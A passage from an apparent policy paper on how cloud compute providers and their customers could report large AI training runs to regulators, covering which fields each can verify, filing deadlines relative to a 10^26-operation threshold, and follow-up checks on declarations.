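| Estimated operations, with number format and fraction of speed achieved | Customer and provider | Partly in a managed service; hardly at all on bare metal |
| Training or running a model | Customer | Partly, with a classifier and network records |
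| One run or several | Customer | Partly, from which servers exchanged data |
| Computing done elsewhere for the same model | Customer | No |
| Model, purpose and type of training data | Customer | No |
| Safety tests and protection of the finished model | Customer | No, except for the provider's own site security |

The customer could send the last three fields straight to the regulator, with a reference number that matches the provider's part of the form.

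The form should also give the customer's rate of computing, in operations per second. Heim and colleagues want providers to record this because, if a developer splits a run between providers, each provider's total could be below the threshold even though the rate was high enough for a frontier model.

### When to file it

Egan and Heim's warnings at 50% and 80% of a threshold would come too late for the largest clusters. In the example above, 100,000 H100s pass half of 10<sup>26</sup> after about 14 days and 80% after 23. If the provider had 15 days to report, as in the 2024 US proposal, a report triggered by the halfway warning could arrive just after the run had finished. On 10,000 chips, the halfway point comes after nearly five months, so the warnings would leave plenty of time.

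For large clusters, the provider should file the first notice before it hands over the chips. It could also confirm then, as in the UN board's scheme, that the developer had notified its government. The provider would have to file if the contract gives the customer enough computing to pass the threshold. At 40% of rated speed, about 7,900 H100s can perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year, so this rule would also cover companies that rent chips only to run a chatbot. Those companies could declare that they were not training, and the provider would check from time to time that this was still true.

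The provider would file again if the customer added many chips, switched from running models to training one, or did anything else that did not match its declaration. A deadline of a few days would be reasonable for these updates because a large cluster can finish a run quickly. Within about two weeks of the run's end, the provider would report the final chip-hours. If a customer had declared a run of 0.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations but used 69 million H100-hours, officials could ask whether its software had been unusually slow, what else it had done with the chips, or whether the run had been larger than declared.
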